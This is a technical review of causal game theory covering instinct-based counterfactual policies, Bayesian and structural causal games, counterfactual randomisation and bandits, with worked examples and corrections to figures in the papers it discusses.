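The averages across each row are the payoffs of the ordinary game. When one event stands out, both players have an instinct to go to it. Otherwise, each player is equally likely to have an instinct to go to either event, independently of the other player.

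If both follow instinct, they get 3 each in the first two cases. In the other two, they meet at each event a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.75 each. Overall, each gets (3 + 3 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4 = 1.875, more than with the coin. (The rule that Maiti and colleagues print sends both players to the wrong event when one stands out, which would give 0.375. Their figure of 1.875 requires swapping the two events in the rule.)

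This is an ordinary equilibrium in the Bayesian version, where the players' types are their instincts. If player 1's instinct is to go to the ballet, going there yields 2.125 on average and going to the football yields 0.125. If the instinct is to go to the football, going there yields 1.625 on average and going to the ballet yields 0.625. Player 2's payoffs are the same with ballet and football swapped.

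The instincts bring the couple to the same place only three-quarters of the time, less often than the coin does. A signal that coordinated them this often but was unrelated to the events would yield 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 each. Following instinct yields 1.875 each, and the extra 0.75 comes from meeting at the right event. No signal unrelated to the events could match this, because the couple's total payoff in the ordinary game is never more than 3, whereas following instinct gives them 3.75.

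Maiti and colleagues define a causal correlated equilibrium, in which the device can also signal players to follow instinct or use a counterfactual rule. In the Bayesian version, a player's type would include both the signal and the instinct. Here, the coin can't increase the couple's total, because no pair of rules gives them more than 3.75 and the coin can only randomize among those pairs.

Correlated equilibrium and counterfactual policies also have a closer formal connection. In proving a result of Robert Aumann's, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* considers every deviation that is a function of the player's own prescribed action. Counterfactual rules, such as "if I am about to go to the ballet, go to the football instead", have the same form. If the players' instincts, taken together, are independent of the hidden factors that affect payoffs,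 then following instinct is an equilibrium in counterfactual policies exactly when the instincts' joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium of the ordinary game.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) proves that if players share a prior and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected utility, the outcome must be a correlated equilibrium. Aumann assigns probabilities to everything, including the players' own choices, so each state of the world determines what every player does. Game theory has therefore long had functions that map circumstances to actions, but these functions describe players who maximise expected utility, whereas an instinct can be a mistake.

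### What the Bayesian game leaves out

The names of the types make no difference to a Bayesian game. If we rename the types in the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma "bad circumstances" and "good circumstances", scenarios M1 and M2 become the same Bayesian game, with the same prior, payoffs and equilibrium. In that equilibrium, suspects in bad circumstances defect, those in good circumstances cooperate, and everyone gets 0. But suspects who follow their instincts get 0 in M1 and −2.46 in M2.

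The modeller must therefore record each type's default move to predict what unreflective suspects will do. With this small addition, we can calculate the payoff from instinct in either scenario. Maiti and colleagues extend their theorem about payoff matrices to Bayesian games, but the theorem concerns games that omit the instincts. When the types are instincts and the modeller has recorded their default moves, the payoff from instinct has only one possible value.

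A prior, like a payoff matrix, doesn't show how a change in one part of the world would affect the rest. Suppose the share of criminals among suspects rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The table for well-trained officers gives only the current probability of each combination of suspect and instinct, so we could update it in more than one way. If instincts are still right 90 per cent of the time about each kind of suspect, officers will have an instinct to shoot in 34 per cent of encounters. If instead half of the suspects who trigger this instinct are still criminals, and one in 82 of the others still is, they will have it in 59 per cent.

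The causal model supports the first calculation because the officer's instinct responds to cues from the suspect, and changing the number of criminals doesn't change how it responds. A Bayesian modeller could assume the same thing, but that would be a causal assumption, which the prior doesn't contain.

The translation also averages over hidden factors that the players' instincts don't reveal, which discards information about individual cases. Suppose a gambler with an instinct to play M1 switches to M2 and loses. We can tell from the Bayesian game that M1 pays out 15 per cent of the time to gamblers with this instinct, but not how often it would have paid out to those who lost on M2. The second frequency matters for explaining a loss or assigning blame for it, but not for choosing a machine, because the choice comes before the loss.

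### Players who are unsure which causal model is true

Another group of researchers had already combined Bayesian games and causal models for a different purpose. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, study players who don't know which causal model governs their environment. Each possible state of the world is a candidate model. Players receive signals about which candidate is true, update their beliefs and choose interventions. For a lone player, the value of action a is

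$$\sum_g P(g) \sum_c P_g(c \mid do(a))\,u(c),$$

where g is a candidate model, P(g) is the player's belief in it, c is a consequence and u(c) is its utility. The player calculates what a would achieve under each model, then averages over the models. In the version for several players, each player does this given the others' actions, and an equilibrium is a combination of actions from which nobody gains by deviating alone. (The printed formula for several players omits the sum over models, although the theorem for a lone player includes it.)

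Under standard decision theories, people should weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but these theories leave open the old question of where the probabilities linking actions to outcomes come from. Gonzalez Soto, Danks and colleagues (2019) argue in *Choosing with unknown causal information* that causal models can supply these probabilities.

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues' games have no instincts, because they treat every action as an intervention. A player can learn about the model but can't condition on what they were about to do. If the candidate models were M1 and M2 of the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, it wouldn't matter to these players which was true, but players in Maiti and colleagues' framework would need to know. Both groups use the name "causal Nash equilibrium", but for different concepts.

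A single Bayesian game can contain both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the officer in the sheriff's dilemma doesn't know whether their own training was good, and the suspects' behaviour is fixed as before. If the officer assigns probability q to good training, following instinct has an expected payoff of −0.11q − 0.99(1 − q). This is better than the −0.2 from never shooting only if q is above about 0.90. By symmetry, doing the opposite of instinct is better than never shooting only if q is below about 0.10. Between these values, the officer does best by never shooting.

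An instinct to shoot is also evidence about the officer's training, since poorly trained officers have it in 82 per cent of encounters and well-trained ones in 18 per cent. If the officer initially thinks good and bad training are equally likely, the instinct doesn't change the probability that the suspect is a criminal, which stays at 0.1.

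## How do structural causal games handle instincts and counterfactuals?

A structural causal game (SCG) combines a game with a causal model, but it has no function for a player's instinct, meaning what they would do by default. Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed SCGs in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) to answer causal questions about strategic situations, such as how a worker would have fared with a degree. If the modeller adds the instinct as a variable that the player sees before choosing, a counterfactual policy becomes an ordinary strategy. Maiti and colleagues argue that SCGs can't represent instincts or counterfactual policies, which is true of an SCG that contains only moves and payoffs.

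### Influence diagrams

SCGs build on influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as a graph. Its nodes are chance variables, decisions and payoffs, and arrows run into each node from the things it depends on. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the player sees that variable before choosing. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which extend the format to several players, mainly to represent and solve games more efficiently.

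Hammond and colleagues illustrate MAIDs with a version of Michael Spence's job-market game. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to hire them. The worker gets 5 if hired, but loses 1 by going to university if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gets 3 from hiring a hard worker, −2 from hiring a lazy one, −1 from rejecting a hard worker and 0 from rejecting a lazy one.

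In the diagram, the worker's temperament has arrows to the worker's decision and to both payoffs. It has no arrow to the firm's decision, because the firm sees only whether the worker went to university.

The modeller specifies how likely each value of a chance variable or payoff is, given the variables with arrows into it. The modeller does not do this for decisions. Each player instead chooses a decision rule $\pi_D(d \mid pa_D)$, which gives the probability of each move d after each thing the player might see, $pa_D$. The probability of a complete outcome v is then

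$$P^{\pi}(v) = \prod_{V \text{ not a decision}} P(v \mid pa_V)\;\prod_{D \text{ a decision}} \pi_D(d \mid pa_D).$$

Like a causal game, a MAID can be exponentially smaller than the equivalent game tree. It can also show structure that is hard to see in the tree. Suppose the firm cares only about whether its employees have degrees. We can then work out its best response to a graduate without considering the worker's temperament or strategy. The game tree has no separate part we could solve this way, because the firm's decision points for hard-working and lazy graduates belong to the same information set.

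### Decisions without a mechanism

The arrows between chance variables in a MAID may represent mere correlations. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID whose arrows are all causal, so we can use it to predict the effects of interventions. In an SCG, each variable is also a function of its parents and its own hidden factor, except that decisions have no function until the players choose their rules. Formally, an SCG is a causal game that becomes an SCM whenever all players adopt deterministic rules.

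Hammond and colleagues also introduce mechanised graphs, which add a node, called a mechanism, for how each variable gets its value. A decision's mechanism is the player's decision rule, and any other variable's mechanism is its probabilities or payoffs. An arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule means that the player may need to know about that mechanism to choose well. In the job market, each player's best rule depends on the other's, so there are arrows in both directions. The worker's payoffs have an arrow to the worker's rule but not to the firm's, because a firm that knows the worker's rule doesn't also need to know the worker's payoffs.

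The modeller then specifies how players choose their rules. Usually players choose best responses. If each player makes only one decision, the possible outcomes are then the Nash equilibria. Hammond and colleagues note that the same format could describe players who always randomise, or who minimise their own payoffs.

Mechanised graphs let us distinguish interventions that players know about when they choose their rules from interventions that they don't. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind pre-policy and the second kind post-policy. Suppose the government makes every worker go to university. If the intervention is pre-policy, the firm infers nothing from a degree. Hiring a graduate is worth 0.5 to the firm on average and rejecting one −0.5, so it hires everyone and the average worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the intervention is post-policy, the firm keeps the rule it had already chosen.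 If it had expected no graduates and planned to reject any who applied, the average worker gets −1.5.

### Would the worker have been better off with a degree?

A counterfactual query in an SCG can have several answers, because the game can have several equilibria. The job-market game has the following ones.

| Equilibrium | Worker goes to university | Firm hires non-graduates | Firm hires graduates | Worker's average payoff |
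|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No university** | Never | Always | With any probability q | 5 |
| **Some university** | Half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | 80 per cent of the time | Always | 4 |
| **Universal university** | Always | At most 60 per cent of the time | Always | 3.5 |

Suppose a worker did not go to university, and we want to know what their payoff would have been if they had. For each equilibrium, we update our beliefs about the hidden factors using what we observed, set the worker's decision to "go" while keeping the firm's rule the same, and calculate the average payoff under the updated beliefs.

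The worker did not go to university, which rules out the equilibrium in which everyone goes. In the equilibrium in which no one goes, staying away reveals nothing about the worker's temperament. University would have reduced the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average and led to a job worth 5 with probability q, so the answer is 5q − 1.5, which can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

In the some-university equilibrium, only one non-graduate in three is hard-working. The firm hires every graduate, so the answer is

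$$\tfrac{1}{3}(5-1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(5-2) = \tfrac{10}{3} \approx 3.33.$$

Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, but this is correct only for the no-university equilibrium with q equal to 1.

The calculation is harder if we change a player's rule instead of a single decision. Suppose we know that the worker's rule is never to go to university, and we ask what would happen if the rule were to always go. The firm might then have chosen a different rule too. We could recompute every player's rule, or only the rules that the change could have affected. Hammond and colleagues discuss both options and generally use the first because it is simpler. In this example, both give 3.5.

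Structural causal games also need a convention for players who randomise. Many different functions of a hidden random draw could lead a firm to hire 80 per cent of non-graduates, and these can give different answers about what the firm would have done in another situation. Hammond and colleagues assume a separate, independent draw for each rule and each situation. This assumption affects the counterfactuals but leaves the players' behaviour unchanged, so we could not test it by observing that behaviour.

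Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, deal with multiple equilibria by giving the model a rule for selecting one. An intervention can change a variable, a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule. They then solve for the equilibrium again. Actions have functions in their model, but these are the conditions for equilibrium play, so they can't describe an instinct that leads a player into a mistake.

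### When only some players know about an intervention

An intervention may be visible to one player and hidden from another. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend causal games to cover this case. They prove that four basic operations are enough to build any intervention: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable. To predict an intervention's effect, they let the players who don't know about it choose their decision rules first, then apply the intervention and let the other players respond.

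They use this to analyse commitment, in which a leader fixes a decision rule before the game begins. Their example has the following payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is always better for the leader than B, so in the only equilibrium the leader plays T, the follower plays L and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. Committing to a coin toss between T and B yields 3.5, because the follower still prefers R. The best commitment is to play T two-thirds of the time. The follower is then indifferent between L and R, and the leader gets about 3.67 if the follower chooses R.

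The leader benefits only because the follower knows about the commitment. If the leader secretly commits to B, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2, but their payoff table gives 1.)

### Players with no natural behaviour

In an appendix to the July 2025 revision of their report, Maiti and colleagues make four criticisms of SCGs:

1. An SCG has no natural distribution over actions.
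2. It leaves out unobserved confounding.
3. Adding a default action would not give it instincts.
4. It defines counterfactuals that we often can't calculate from data.

Maiti and colleagues write that Hammond and colleagues collapse Pearl's three layers into one by treating every action as an intervention. This is a fair description of the actions, but SCGs can still be used to answer questions from all three layers. Hammond and colleagues define predictions, interventions and counterfactuals separately, as the query about the worker illustrates.

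As an example of what SCGs can't represent, Maiti and colleagues use the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with instincts that are unrelated to anything else, which they call the Markovian Prisoner's Dilemma. Following instinct is better than mutual defection if the suspects' instinct is to cooperate 90 per cent of the time, and worse if it is to cooperate 50 per cent of the time. (The slightly different payoffs that Maiti and colleagues print for these two scenarios would be right if betraying a silent partner yielded 0 instead of −0.5, and mutual defection −2 instead of −1.9.)

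An SCG can represent both scenarios. Because such an instinct is only a mixed strategy, we can make it each suspect's decision rule. But nothing in the SCG shows that this rule is the suspects' natural behaviour rather than one they chose.

Maiti and colleagues also claim that suspects with the 50 per cent instinct would get −1.46 by doing the opposite. This can't be right, because reversing a fair coin toss still leaves each outcome with a 50 per cent chance. The suspects would still get −2.60, which is worse than the −1.9 from mutual defection.

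The claim would nearly hold if their instinct were to cooperate only 10 per cent of the time. Following it would yield −2.22 and doing the opposite −1.50. But doing the opposite would not be an equilibrium, because either suspect could do better by always defecting. The Causal Prisoner's Dilemma is a stronger case for instincts, because the suspects' instincts in that game carry information about their circumstances.

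### Hidden factors that affect choices and payoffs

Hammond and colleagues assume that all their models are Markovian, meaning each variable has its own hidden factor, independent of the others. Maiti and colleagues conclude that structural causal games ignore unobserved confounders.

The independence assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a modeller can turn a hidden factor that affects several variables into a chance variable with arrows to all of them. The remaining hidden factors are then independent, and no player has to observe the new variable. Dadgostari and Nazemi adopt this as a general convention in their graphs.

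In the job-market game, the firm can't see the worker's temperament, which affects both the worker's education and the firm's payoff. If the firm judged the value of a degree by how its past employees performed, temperament would be an unobserved confounder.

But Maiti and colleagues study a factor that influences a player's action without the player seeing it. In an SCG, an arrow from a hidden factor to a decision would let the player see the factor, as the worker knows their own temperament. If we leave out the arrows from the suspects' circumstances to their decisions, the circumstances affect payoffs but not what the suspects do. The SCG is then the same for scenarios M1 and M2, which differ only in how circumstances produce instincts.

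Maiti and colleagues also state a theorem that causal games are a larger class than SCGs. They prove it by assuming that each payoff matrix corresponds to exactly one SCG, whose only variables are the players' decisions and payoffs. The proof therefore repeats their earlier result that many causal games share one payoff matrix, and it does not apply to SCGs with additional variables.

### Adding the instinct as a chance variable

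Maiti and colleagues give two objections to the reply that an SCG could include a default action. First, the player cannot know which function of the hidden factors should be the default. Second, a player who uses a default that depends on hidden factors must be able to observe them, so they are no longer hidden.

Neither objection holds if the default is a separate chance variable. The modeller chooses its function, just as the modeller of a causal game chooses the function for the instinct. The player sees only the result. Similarly, a driver who sees the fuel warning light doesn't see the fuel. (In scenario M2, a suspect who knows the whole model can infer their circumstances from their instinct, but this is also true in Maiti and colleagues' own version.)

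To convert the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma into an SCG that includes instincts:

1. Add a chance variable for each suspect's circumstances, which are bad with probability 0.6.
2. Add a chance variable for each suspect's instinct, with an arrow from that suspect's circumstances. Its function is $X_i' = 1 - U_i$ in M1 and $X_i' = U_i$ in M2.
3. Draw an arrow from each suspect's instinct to that suspect's decision, and no arrow from the circumstances to the decision.
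4. Draw arrows to both payoffs from both decisions and both suspects' circumstances.

Each suspect's decision rule now gives a probability of cooperating after each instinct, which is a counterfactual policy. Any pair of rules leads to the same moves in the same circumstances as in the causal game, so the SCG has the same 4×4 payoff matrix and the same equilibria. The construction also satisfies the Markovian assumption. If the suspects' circumstances were correlated, we could combine those circumstances into one chance variable with arrows to both instincts.

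We limit a suspect to interventional actions by deleting the arrow from the instinct to the decision. We make a suspect follow instinct by fixing the decision rule so that the decision matches the instinct.

Maiti and Bareinboim use almost the same structure in the appendix to *Learning in Causal Markov Games*. When players adopt counterfactual policies, the paper replaces the original SCM with a "counterfactual submodel", in which the instinct is a separate variable. A natural function produces the instinct from the current state and the player's hidden factor, and the policy produces the move from the state and the instinct. The hidden factor can influence the move only through the instinct. An SCG built as above has this structure once the players have chosen their rules.

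Hammond and colleagues describe settable systems, an earlier framework that splits each variable open to intervention into a "response" (the value its mechanism would produce) and a "setting" (the value that takes effect).

One remaining difference from a causal game is that the modeller has to record separately that the instinct is the player's default move, as in a Bayesian game whose types are instincts. In Hammond and colleagues' framework, the modeller can do this by stipulating that a player always adopts the rule "follow the instinct". A player who starts to deliberate switches from this rule to a best response.

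Maiti and colleagues anticipate such an extension and object that it "would ultimately collapse the SCG framework into that of CNFG". They thereby concede that an extended SCG could express what a causal normal-form game can. Their criticisms are a good reason to include instincts in an SCG, but they don't show that doing so is impossible.

### What the mechanised graph adds

We can also use an SCG to ask what happens if the suspects' instincts change. Suppose both suspects are in scenario M1, where following instinct is the equilibrium and each gets 0. Stress then reverses their judgement, which puts them in M2. In the mechanised graph, this reversal is an intervention on the functions that produce the instincts, and its effect depends on who knows about it.

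| Who knows that judgement has reversed | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither suspect** | Follows instinct | Follows instinct | −2.46, −2.46 |
| **Both suspects** | Does the opposite | Does the opposite | 0, 0 |
| **Only player 1** | Always defects | Follows instinct | 0, −8.88 |

The last case uses Mishra and colleagues' method. Player 2 keeps the rule that was best in M1, and player 1 chooses the best response to it in M2. That response is to always defect, which yields 0, slightly more than the −0.24 from doing the opposite of instinct. Player 2 would have been much better off if player 1 had also known nothing.

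Maiti and colleagues compare M1 and M2 as separate games, each with its own equilibrium. The distinction between known and unknown interventions also applies to players who have learned to trust their instincts and don't notice when those instincts become unreliable.

### Counterfactuals that data can't settle

Finally, Maiti and colleagues object that Hammond and colleagues' procedure for counterfactuals starts from the probabilities of the hidden factors, which researchers rarely know. They accept that the procedure gives counterfactuals a clear meaning, but point out that this doesn't make them identifiable, meaning possible to calculate from the available data.

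One counterfactual question is what a suspect in the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma would have got by defecting, given what the suspect got by cooperating. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperated and got 0, both suspects must have had good circumstances, so player 1 would have got −3 by defecting.

An experiment that assigned player 1's moves at random would not reveal this. It would show that cooperating yields −1.5 in 36 per cent of rounds, −1 in 48 per cent and 0 in 16 per cent, and that defecting yields 0 in 84 per cent and −3 in 16 per cent. The results would be the same if the −3 came in some of the rounds where cooperating would have yielded −1, but then a player who cooperated and got 0 would also have got 0 by defecting. We could not tell the two models apart however many rounds we ran, because player 1 makes only one move in each.

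The criticism is correct, but it applies to every SCM, including those that define causal games. Hammond and colleagues explain how to answer a counterfactual query when we know the model, and they state that this requires knowing the functions that relate the variables. They don't claim that we can always learn those functions. Dadgostari and Nazemi study this problem for systems in equilibrium. They prove that, for one class of linear systems observed only through unknown sensors, passive observation reveals nothing definite about how the variables affect one another.

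Counterfactual policies are easier to evaluate because a researcher can test them without knowing how a past round would have gone otherwise. As with the gamblers, the researcher can ask players to do the opposite of their instinct and measure the payoff.

### Counterfactual questions and counterfactual policies

Much of this dispute comes from using "counterfactual" to mean two things. Hammond and colleagues use it for a question an analyst asks about a game, such as how a worker would have fared with a degree. Maiti and colleagues usually use it for a policy a player follows, such as going against an instinct.

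Questions about instincts and counterfactuals can have the same mathematical form. In the some-university equilibrium, the worker's counterfactual payoff is $E[Y_{go} \mid \text{did not go}]$, the average payoff from going to university among workers who did not go. The gambler's expected payoff from switching machines is $E[Y_{M2} \mid X' = M1]$. But the gambler notices the urge to play M1 in time to play M2 instead, so this is the expected payoff from an available option. The worker has already decided, so the answer of 3.33 is useful only to an outsider. The worker knew their own temperament when choosing, and would have expected 4 from university if hard-working and 3 if lazy.

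A policy can depend only on what a player knows before acting, so some counterfactual questions can't be turned into policies. For example, no player can follow the rule "defect if cooperating would yield 0", because they don't learn what cooperating yields until after they have moved.

Whether a policy counts as counterfactual also depends on how we write the model. In Maiti and colleagues' SCM, the instinct and the move are two values of the same variable, one natural and one imposed, so a rule that uses both belongs to layer 3. In the extended SCG, they are separate variables, and the gambler's payoff from switching is $E[Y \mid do(D = M2), X' = M1]$. This is a layer-2 quantity, the effect of an intervention among people with a particular characteristic. The gambler's behavior and win rate are the same in both models.

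## Can an agent carry out a counterfactual policy?

An agent can carry out a counterfactual policy if it can notice its intended action before executing it, and if noticing the intention doesn't change it. Causal games assume that both conditions hold. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an experimental procedure called counterfactual randomisation, which puts these assumptions into practice and also lets the agent learn which policy is best.

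### Recording the intention before randomising the move

Counterfactual randomisation adds one measurement to an ordinary randomised trial:

1. Let the agent deliberate as usual, and interrupt it just before it acts.
2. Record the action it was about to take, x′.
3. Draw an action x at random, with every action equally likely, and have the agent carry it out.
4. Record the reward.
5. After many rounds, average the rewards separately for each combination of intended and executed action.

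The estimate for one combination is

$$\hat{E}[Y_x \mid X'=x'] = \frac{\text{total reward in rounds with intention } x' \text{ and action } x}{\text{number of such rounds}}.$$

The random draw doesn't depend on the hidden factors, so the rounds in which gamblers intended to play M1 but played M2 are a fair sample of all the rounds in which they intended to play M1. The average therefore converges to the true value.

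The casino's inspectors could have done this by noting which machine each gambler was heading for. With 400 gamblers, they would have had about 100 in each of the four combinations of intended machine and machine played. For gamblers with a given intention, the two win rates, 15 and 45 per cent, differ by 30 percentage points. The standard error of that difference would be about six points, so the inspectors would almost certainly have detected it.

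With two machines, they could also have found the 45 per cent by subtraction, using the trial and the records of ordinary play, but subtraction is not enough with three. For example, suppose two casinos each have three machines, and gamblers are equally likely to want each one.

| Chance of winning on | The intended machine | The next machine along | The remaining machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Casino A** | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
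| **Casino B** | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |

(The machine after M3 is M1.) In both casinos, gamblers who follow their intentions win 20 per cent of the time, and every machine pays out 30 per cent of the time in an ordinary trial. But the best policy wins 35 per cent of the time in casino A and 70 per cent in casino B, and only a trial that records intentions can distinguish the two casinos.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses actions at random for a fixed number of rounds, then always chooses the action with the highest estimated reward for its current intention. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a version that learns continuously by running a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm, UCB, for each intended action. UCB favours actions whose estimated rewards are high or still uncertain. With K actions and T rounds, the total regret grows at most in proportion to K√(T log T), so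 the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in some problems an algorithm that ignores intentions loses at least 0.5 per round compared with one that uses them, however long it runs. They refer to the greedy casino for the construction, but the loss there is only 0.15 (0.45 minus 0.30). The loss would be 0.5 if each machine always paid gamblers who had intended to play the other one and never paid anyone else.

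### Which intention counts?

A gambler may lean towards M1, reconsider and head for M2, then turn back. Under Bareinboim and colleagues' rule, only the final choice counts. Maiti and colleagues adopt the same rule, and acknowledge that an agent could reason forever without reaching a decision.

The rule makes sense because the final intention is what the agent would have done if nobody had interrupted. Rounds in which the random draw matches that intention should therefore pay the same as ordinary play, which lets a researcher combine the experiment with existing records. A gambler's first urge wouldn't allow this, because gamblers don't always act on it.

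But the final intention isn't always the most informative one. Suppose each gambler's first urge follows the casino's rule about drink and lights, and the gambler then switches to the other machine with probability r, for unrelated reasons. The machine they finally settle on wins with probability 0.15 + 0.30r, and the other one with probability 0.45 − 0.30r.

| Chance of switching after the first urge (r) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
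|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow the final intention** | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Go against the final intention** | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Go against the first urge** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If gamblers switch half the time, their final intention is useless to them, but they could still win 45 per cent of the time by using their first urge. A lone player who knew the payoffs would do at least as well by recording both. The last-intention rule therefore determines the agent's natural action, but a good policy may need to use an earlier stage of the deliberation.

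A more serious problem arises when the agent knows the policy. A gambler who has learned to go against their intentions notices an urge to play M1 and resolves to play M2. If this resolution now counts as the final intention, the policy requires the gambler to play M1, but deciding to do so creates a new intention to reverse. The gambler never settles on a machine, because the policy always requires the one they don't intend to play.

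The formal definition avoids the loop because one function produces the intention and a separate function, the policy, turns it into a move. The policy's output never feeds back into the intention. A person does both steps in their own mind, so they need a way to fix the intention before applying the policy. They could write down the name of a machine and not revise it.

The loop can also develop gradually. An experiment's estimates describe how agents formed their intentions during the experiment. If gamblers later start to anticipate the reversal and correct for it, r rises, and going against the final intention becomes worse than a fixed choice once r exceeds one half. A gambler would eventually discover this, but only if they kept updating the estimates after the experiment.

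### Does asking change the intention?

Asking people what they are about to do may change what they choose. A researcher can check by randomly dividing gamblers into two groups. One group names a machine and then plays it, while the other plays without being asked. If asking has no effect, the two groups should choose each machine at the same rate and win on it at the same rate.

With two machines, this check covers everything a policy's payoff depends on. The frequency of each choice, the win rate for gamblers who make it, and the results of an ordinary trial together determine the win rate for all four combinations of intention and action. With three or more machines, the groups could match on these figures and still differ in how well a counterfactual policy would work, as casinos A and B show.

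Occasional errors in the recorded intention do limited harm. If a fifth of gamblers in the original casino name the wrong machine, independently of the hidden factors, playing the other machine still wins 0.45 − 0.30 × 0.2 = 39 per cent of the time. Random errors make the policy worse than a fixed choice only if more than half of the gamblers name the wrong machine.

### When a machine acts on a person's intention

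The loop is easier to avoid if one party forms the intention and another acts on it. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example, a shop manager decides whether to reorder stock, and a computer system sees both the stock level and the manager's decision before placing the order. With their numbers, the shop gets a reward in 90 per cent of periods if the system does the opposite of what the manager intended, and in 10 per cent if it does what the manager intended. They call such a system semi-autonomous, and credit the connection with counterfactual policies to a 2022 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim, *Can Humans Be Out of the Loop?*

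Statisticians have a similar concept, the natural value of treatment, which is the treatment a patient would receive if nobody intervened. Mats Stensrud and colleagues study treatment rules that use a clinician's intended choice as an input. As with a lone player's instinct, the best rule that uses both the intended treatment and the patient's notes does at least as well as the best rule that uses only the notes. Economists have studied a closely related quantity, the effect of treatment on the treated, since the 1980s.

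Bareinboim and colleagues argue that the manager's intention differs from the stock level, even though a learning algorithm treats both as inputs. The stock level exists however the shop places its orders, but the intention exists only if the manager still considers each order, and the system can use it only by intercepting it. A shop that replaced the manager with a fully automatic system would lose the intentions, and if it had never recorded them, its data wouldn't show what it had lost.

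Recording intentions also gives the system more to learn. Suppose there are 20 possible stock levels and five order sizes. A system that ignores the manager's intention has to learn about 100 combinations of stock level and order. One that uses it has to learn about 500 combinations of stock level, intended order and actual order, and for each combination it must estimate both the immediate reward and what is likely to happen next.

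Asking a person every time can be burdensome. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore consider hybrid policies, in which the system first decides from the current state whether to ask. A limit on how often it may ask becomes a constraint in a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. For instance, the limit might allow a self-driving car to ask for the driver's input during at most 10 per cent of the driving time.

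In the casino, every gambler's intention is equally useful, so a system that consulted a random tenth of those intentions would win 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 31.5 per cent of the time. If intentions were informative in only a tenth of situations, and the system could recognise those situations in advance, it would win as often by consulting that tenth as by consulting every intention.

### Which other counterfactuals can an experiment sample?

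Counterfactual randomisation works because an experimenter can intervene between the intention and the act. In *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), Raghavan and Bareinboim ask more generally which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can physically sample from. In *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* (2026), Park and Lee restate the condition for doing this and use it to define the actions available to a learner.

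Applying the condition means listing every variable that must take a value for the counterfactual to occur, along with the inputs each must receive. If a variable appears twice with different inputs, no experiment can sample the distribution, because the variable's mechanism would have to respond to both inputs in the same case.

The gambler's payoff from switching machines passes this test because the list contains the gambler's natural choice, M1, and the payoff from playing M2, and each variable appears once. The payoffs from both machines on the same play fail it because the payoff variable appears twice. An experiment can therefore measure how often M2 pays gamblers who wanted M1, but it can't directly measure how often M2 would have paid the gamblers who lost on M1.

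Park and Lee's example of a counterfactual that passes is set in a hospital. A patient describes their health, a physician and an AI tool each assess the description, and both assessments affect the outcome. The hospital could give the physician the patient's own words and give the AI tool a standardised version, perhaps with the exaggeration removed. The physician and the tool would then respond to different descriptions of the same patient, but this creates no conflict because each makes only one assessment.

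One failing case is a chain in which X affects Z, Z affects W, and W affects the outcome. Suppose a drug's dose affects blood pressure, which affects kidney function, which affects recovery. A researcher wants to observe a patient whose kidneys function as they would after a low dose but whose blood pressure is as it would be after a high dose. The kidneys respond to the dose only through blood pressure, so the patient's blood pressure would have to respond to both doses at once.

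This restriction concerns what can physically happen to one patient, whose body can't go through the same situation twice. A hospital could, however, run a computer program twice on the same description, and a modeller could then represent the two runs as separate variables.

Even when a distribution passes the test, an experimenter may lack the means to sample from it. The hospital, for example, needs an interface that can give the physician and the AI tool different descriptions. Park and Lee acknowledge that ethical, safety or technical constraints may rule out such arrangements.

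### Bandits with counterfactual actions

Park and Lee apply the condition to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Their learner knows which variables affect which others, but not the functions involved. The learner can leave the system alone or fix variables, and it can also send different values of one variable to different parts of the system.

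In one example, W affects the outcome Y directly and through the chain W → Z → X → Y. A hidden factor affects both Z and Y. All variables are 0 or 1, and the learner wants Y to be 1. If the learner fixes only W, so that Y and Z receive the same value, Y is 1 at most 24 per cent of the time. According to Park and Lee, this rises to 88 per cent if Y receives W = 0 directly and Z receives W = 1, compared with 82 per cent for the best way of fixing both W and X.

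With the printed functions, the counterfactual action and fixing W and X both succeed about 82 per cent of the time. But the counterfactual action can be better in similar systems. In the example, random noise changes the value of X in 10 per cent of rounds. If this fell to 5 per cent, the counterfactual action would succeed about 86 per cent of the time, while fixing W and X would still succeed 82 per cent of the time.

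The advantage has the same source as the gambler's. Z responds to the hidden factor, so letting Z take its natural value preserves information about that factor that fixing X would discard. Park and Lee prove that if the outcome shares no hidden factor with the variables that influence it, the learner can do no better than to fix the outcome's direct causes, and so does not need counterfactual actions.

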